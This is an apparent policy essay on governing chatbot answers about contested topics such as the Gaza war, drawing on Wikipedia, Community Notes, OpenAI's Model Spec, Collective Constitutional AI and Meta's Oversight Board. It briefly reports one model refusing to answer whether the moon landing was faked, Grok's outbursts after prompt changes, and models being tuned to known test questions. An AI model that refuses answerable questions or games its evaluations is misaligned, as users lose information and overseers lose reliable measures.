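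| Page history | Show what changed and when | A public log of changes to rules and prompts | Yes, by OpenAI for its rules | Leaves out training and retrieval |
| Request for comment (RfC) | Settle disputed wording | Public input, then a written decision with reasons | Public input, yes | The company decides |
| 500-edit threshold | Make throwaway accounts costly | A track record before someone can propose wording | Yes, in Community Notes | Favours people with time |
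| Appeals and arbitration | Correct bad decisions | An outside panel that hears complaints | Yes, for posts, by Meta | The company can reject its advice |
| One-revert rule | Slow down edit wars | A waiting period before rule changes | Unclear | Can delay corrections |
| Topic bans | Remove people who distort articles | Conflict-of-interest rules for raters and policy staff | Unclear | Outsiders can't check compliance |

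### Source ratings by subject

Source ratings are probably the easiest procedure to transfer, because a retrieval system already has to rank pages. If a user asks how many people an airstrike killed, the system could find ten pages, drop those rated poorly on this conflict, and pass the rest to the model with labels such as "news agency", "Israeli government" or "Gaza Health Ministry". The model can then attribute each figure. Labels would also keep the sponsor's name attached to text from Clock Tower X's websites.

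The nearest example comes from medicine. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. This shows that a developer can give one subject its own set of sources. Medicine is an easier place to start than the war in Gaza because journals, regulators and clinical guidelines already rank much of the medical evidence, while nobody ranks evidence about the war in a way that both sides accept.

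A developer could save time by copying Wikipedia's list of source ratings, but would also copy the list's circularity and give campaigners another reason to fight over every rating. It would be better for the developer to check matched samples of claims from each source. The ratings should also vary by subject, as the Anti-Defamation League's rating does on Wikipedia.

Publishing the reasons for a rating matters even more for a company than for Wikipedia. When Wikipedia editors downgrade a source, they remove its citations one at a time, so others have time to object. A company's new rating could change a great many answers within an hour without anyone outside the company knowing. If the list were public, The Electronic Intifada or NGO Monitor could look up its own rating and point out a mistake. People could also use the list to try to manipulate the ratings, but this would be hard because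 a reputation for checking facts takes years to build.

### Stricter handling of listed subjects

A developer could keep a public list of contentious topics, as Wikipedia does, and set extra requirements for them. These could include searching the web before every answer, attributing disputed claims, and testing each new model in Arabic and Hebrew before release.

Deciding which questions belong to a subject is the hard part. Wikipedia's arbitrators took almost three weeks to settle whether a war between Israel and Iran was part of the Arab-Israeli conflict. A chatbot has to sort each question in a fraction of a second, and it will sometimes misclassify one about an Israeli football club. The user then waits a few extra seconds if the stricter handling is another search, but gets no answer if it is a refusal. So developers should use the list to trigger more care with sources and save refusals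 for exceptional cases.

### A public record of rules, prompts and answers

OpenAI's Model Spec has something fairly close to a Wikipedia page history. OpenAI publishes the text, a change log and dated summaries. In the entry for 12 September 2025, for example, it explains that the top level of authority is now called "Root" and that users and developers can't override it.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and staff from a range of departments approve the final version. OpenAI says many changes began with public feedback. It also compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs something like case law to settle unforeseen situations.

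The case law is the least developed part. The Spec contains sample answers, but OpenAI deliberately keeps their number small, and they leave open the question of genocide in Gaza. The log also includes much less of the argument than a talk page does. In the September 2025 entry, OpenAI credits public input for "several other improvements" without identifying them, so participants can't tell whether their comments made a difference. OpenAI could easily fix this by publishing a paragraph of reasons with each change to its rules on contested subjects, including the best objection and why staff rejected it.

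System prompts need the same treatment. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, observed that Anthropic publishes Claude's prompts while other labs keep theirs private. xAI now publishes Grok's too. A log that updated automatically could have exposed the unauthorised change behind Grok's outburst about South Africa. Whoever made that change would probably not have recorded it in a log kept by hand.

A more serious objection is that logs cover the rules, while users read private answers that may never appear again. Testing partly addresses this. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o followed the Spec 72% of the time across a set of scenarios, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover the whole document, from safety to writing style, so a model could do well overall and still answer questions about Gaza badly.

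A developer could go further by publishing its models' answers. It could ask every new model the same set of, say, 200 questions about the conflict, many times each and in several languages, and post all the results. Journalists and campaigners could then argue about the same text and compare it with the previous model's. The developer might train its models to do well on the questions it knows, so an outside group should also hold a second set that the developer has not seen. Neither set would cover long conversations, where a user's earlier messages can change the answer.

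### Replacing the RfC

Developers should be cautious about copying Wikipedia's request for comment (RfC). In The Signpost in July 2026, the veteran Dutch editor Lodewijk argued that the format has to serve five purposes at once: producing ideas, refining the wording, measuring support, changing minds and making the outcome legitimate.

A small group, often with a stake in the result, writes the proposal. Other editors then criticise it, suggest amendments and say whether they support it, all in one thread. A closer may have to find a consensus in two hundred comments. Lodewijk thinks this process lets editors add a rule for a new problem but rarely lets them agree to rethink an old one, which is partly why so many of Wikipedia's policies still date from the early 2000s. He doesn't blame the editors, whose discussions he considers well argued. One of the alternatives he mentions is Polis,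 a tool that Taiwan's vTaiwan process used to find common ground on regulating Uber.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had already used Polis to write rules for an AI model in 2023 (Huang, Siddarth et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and asked them how a chatbot should behave. Each person voted on at least 30 short statements before adding any of their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicate, nonsensical and irrelevant ones.

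The software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If 98% and 30% agree, the score is about 0.29, even though a majority of all participants may support the statement. Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one. The researchers kept adding statements to the rules until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723, a cutoff that resulted from that target rather than from a principle.

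About half of the concepts in the public's rules were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one on each set of rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, such as age and religion, and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. The two models did not measurably differ in which American political groups their answers resembled most.

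The public's model was more willing to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But it declined more often when asked for political opinions. On the question of genocide in Gaza, the first habit would lead it to answer and the second to decline.

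The experiment shows that a company can turn public votes into a working model. It is weaker evidence that the method would settle a bitter dispute, because most of the statements were easy to agree with. For example, participants supported a rule that the model should be as unbiased as possible "regardless of topic". Almost any Wikipedia editor on either side of the "Gaza genocide" argument would support that rule too, but the participants' votes did not show how to word an unbiased sentence.

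### What OpenAI did with public input

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) avoided some of this vagueness by asking people about specific answers. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

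Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It rejected participants' wish for more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

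OpenAI had a good reason for the refusal, because people who judge one answer at a time can't see the effect of a campaign that sends a million different ones. However, it did not show participants its final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. OpenAI acknowledged this and the concern that a heavily automated process may not seem legitimate. Participants also had to read English, which would exclude many of the Israelis and Palestinians whose opinion of an answer about the conflict matters most.

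The follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), is more useful for disputed wording. It includes about 15,000 criteria that participants used to judge answers to 986 prompts. On whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, some participants wanted arguments on both sides and others wanted the model to take a clear stance. The researchers kept this full record and also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For basic income, the short version calls for thorough pros and cons.

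They then asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores under the criteria, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking in about three quarters of the comparisons. The criteria therefore reflect what people want as a group to some extent, but they predict any one person's view poorly.

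Like an RfC, the full record lets outsiders read the reasons and dispute them, but without the bickering. Hitzig and colleagues say the short version often reflects the biases of the group's dominant perspectives. If three quarters of a panel on Gaza sympathised with one side, the short version could easily drop the other side's criteria.

A developer could combine the better parts of these trials by dividing the RfC's jobs among different people. Anyone could suggest wording and sources. A panel with Israelis, Palestinians and people from uninvolved countries would judge whether each side's case was presented fairly, and specialists would check the facts and the weight given to each view. A named person at the company would then publish a decision with reasons and a review date. This would take weeks, so it would suit recurring terms such as "genocide", "terrorist" and "occupation" better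 than breaking news such as an airstrike.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes uses software in place of a closer. Contributors rate each proposed note, and the software uses their past ratings to estimate which contributors tend to disagree. A note appears under a post only if enough people with different rating histories rate it helpful. Before contributors can write notes, they must build up a record of ratings that match the eventual outcome, a requirement roughly like the 500-edit threshold.

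The system originally went by majority rule. In March 2022 the company, then called Twitter, began requiring agreement across viewpoints instead, a rule known as bridging. It announced the change publicly and showed a banner to the people who rate notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that polarization fell after the change. This is encouraging for anyone who wants rival groups to judge an AI's answers, because the rule seems to affect how people behave as well as which notes are chosen.

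Results on this conflict are less encouraging. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) counted 100,619 notes about Israel and Gaza, of which 6.3% were published. Notes about scams are published much more often, because people on both sides recognise a fraud. Across all subjects, 71.2% of notes leaned the same way as their author, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among published notes, words such as "giveaway" were typical of those supported by both sides, while the name of the Israeli news site Ynet was typical of partisan ones.

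A low publication rate isn't necessarily a failure, since many of the rejected notes may have been bad, but the rule can also block accurate ones. A note that the International Court of Justice has not ruled on genocide and a note that a UN commission has found genocide are both accurate, yet either could be rejected because one side dislikes it. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, cites the criticism that bridging may neglect verifiable but disputed claims. It also cites research showing that published notes tend to be accurate, at least in some fields.

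The bigger problem for a chatbot is that bridging produces no result when people don't agree. X can then leave a post without a note, but a chatbot still has to answer the user. Bridging is therefore a poor way to decide what an answer should say about genocide. It could work well for narrower jobs, such as choosing a name for the barrier or checking that supporters of each side accept the description of their own position. A developer would still need sources and specialists to decide how much weight to give each position.

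Bridging doesn't remove the influence of the most active people either. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small, very active group of contributors affects how stable the outcomes are. Lodewijk made a similar complaint about enthusiasts in RfCs. Unlike with RfCs, though, the researchers could rerun the system on almost five years of data, because X publishes its ratings and the code that processes them. An AI developer that used a panel to judge contested answers could also publish the panel's ratings and the code, without revealing anyone's private conversations.

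### An outside panel

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to give outsiders some power over a technology company's decisions about content. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

The Oversight Board's work on Community Notes shows both the Board's value and its limits. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and introduce a notes system like X's. It did not consult the Board first, as Engadget reports in *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. That November, Meta asked the Board which countries it should leave out if it expanded the system abroad.

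The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* found that notes could improve online discussion but could pose serious human rights risks in repressive countries, some elections and ongoing conflicts. The PDF version, *Community Notes*, adds a concern about coordinated disinformation networks. Engadget reported that the Board advised Meta to withhold the feature from countries with conflict and high polarization, which seems to describe Israel and the Palestinian territories. According to Tech Policy Press, the Board also warned that the basic design may be unsuitable as a platform's main defence against misinformation.

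Speed is one reason for caution. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* cites a finding by the British think tank Demos that Community Notes failed to limit the false information behind Britain's summer 2024 riots because users hardly ever saw the notes. VOX-Pol also notes that the Board made no recommendation on whether expanding the system was wise. Meta had asked only where to leave it out. A panel that waits for the company's questions can miss the most important decision, as the Board did when Meta dropped its fact-checkers.

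An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, nevertheless argues that the Board can meaningfully check a platform's power. Meta's own records offer some support, because a company that ignored the Board would not publish its progress on the Board's recommendations. Meta's progress report for the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations, with 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 marked long term and 2 closed without further updates.

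But Meta often marks a recommendation "complete" without showing that it met the Board's measure of success. Two examples come from a set of cases about the slogan "From the River to the Sea". The Board wanted Meta to give researchers quick access to its data library, and said it would judge success by a full list of applicants showing that at least 75% were admitted within three weeks. Meta improved the application process, declined to share the list, and marked the recommendation complete. The Board also wanted a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said the library let them continue their work. Meta described its consultations with users, reported no survey result, and marked that recommendation complete too.

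An AI panel would need better terms, including the power to choose its own cases and to decide whether the company has carried out a recommendation. Reviewing one chat would seldom be worthwhile, because the same question may produce a different answer tomorrow. Suppose a user complains that a chatbot called the barrier a "security fence". The panel could have the company ask the question 100 times in three languages, count how often the phrase appears, and find out whether it comes from the training, the prompt or a retrieved page. If the panel found a pattern, it could order a correction or a published explanation.

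### Rules made for rivals

The one-revert rule and topic bans are the hardest of Wikipedia's procedures to apply to AI answers. Both exist because Wikipedia's editors can undo each other's work, but a company's employees don't normally fight over a system prompt in public.

The nearest equivalent to the one-revert rule is a limit on hasty changes. A developer could wait two weeks before changing its rules on a listed subject, and use the time to test the new version and invite comments. Wikipedia's rule limits how often editors can restore an earlier version, but a developer should be able to undo a change at once. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI was right to remove the suspected instruction within days.

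The nearest equivalent to a topic ban would apply to the raters who score sample answers and the staff who write the rules. A developer could ask them to disclose recent work for governments or advocacy groups involved in the conflict, and keep anyone with such a tie off the subject. The case of the NGO Monitor employee who hid his job while editing Wikipedia shows why disclosure is worth requiring. The developer could also compare raters' scores and reassign those who consistently favour one side beyond what the sources support.

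It should not exclude people for being Israeli, Palestinian, Jewish or Muslim, because that would remove many of the people who know the subject best. The main weakness is that outsiders can't see who rated what. An auditor could check the disclosures in confidence, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

### Who can overrule whom

All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, makes the strongest version of this objection. It argues that Anthropic's constitution plainly leaves the decisions to Anthropic, and that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

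Anthropic has invited comment on Claude's constitution. In response, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommended in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* that the company tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Anthropic has also met scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It says in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it hopes these conversations "might inform" the constitution, but it does not commit to using them.

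Requiring the company to admit when it overrules those it consults would be a modest improvement. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic promise to consult Amanda Askell, the document's lead author, and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and say so publicly if it overrides either. Askell works for Anthropic and Claude is its model, so this would do little for outsiders. Extending the promise to an independent panel would be more useful. The company could still reject the panel's advice on the word "genocide", but it would have to say so publicly and give its reasons.

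The Wikimedia Foundation could overrule Wikipedia's editors too. One deterrent is that the volunteers could leave and take the articles with them, because anyone may copy the text. Many Spanish-speaking editors did this in 2002 over fears of advertising. A panel advising an AI company can't make the same threat, because its members could resign but couldn't take the model with them.

A company with one owner is also easier for a government to pressure. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes how President Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an investigation into the industry, which its chairman revealed the morning after attending the signing of a voluntary safety agreement with the companies. None of this concerned Gaza, but an official who wanted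 different answers about the war could make the same threats.

Pressure on the Wikimedia Foundation has not obviously moved Wikipedia's articles in its critics' favour, but an AI company could change its chatbot's answers within hours of a single phone call by editing the system prompt. Public logs would make a sudden change to the rules on Israel visible. A company that gave in to pressure could still hide the change by making it in training, so outsiders need to keep testing the answers.

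*Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that government regulation of what AI constitutions contain raises problems under the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. The First Amendment would also make it difficult for Congress to impose a neutrality panel, however well designed. Companies could set up a joint body instead, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are doing for safety testing. Austin objects that the model for that body, the American securities industry's self-regulator, works only because a government agency supervises it. Governments take sides in the war that these answers are about, so a government supervisor would bring back the pressure the body was meant to resist.
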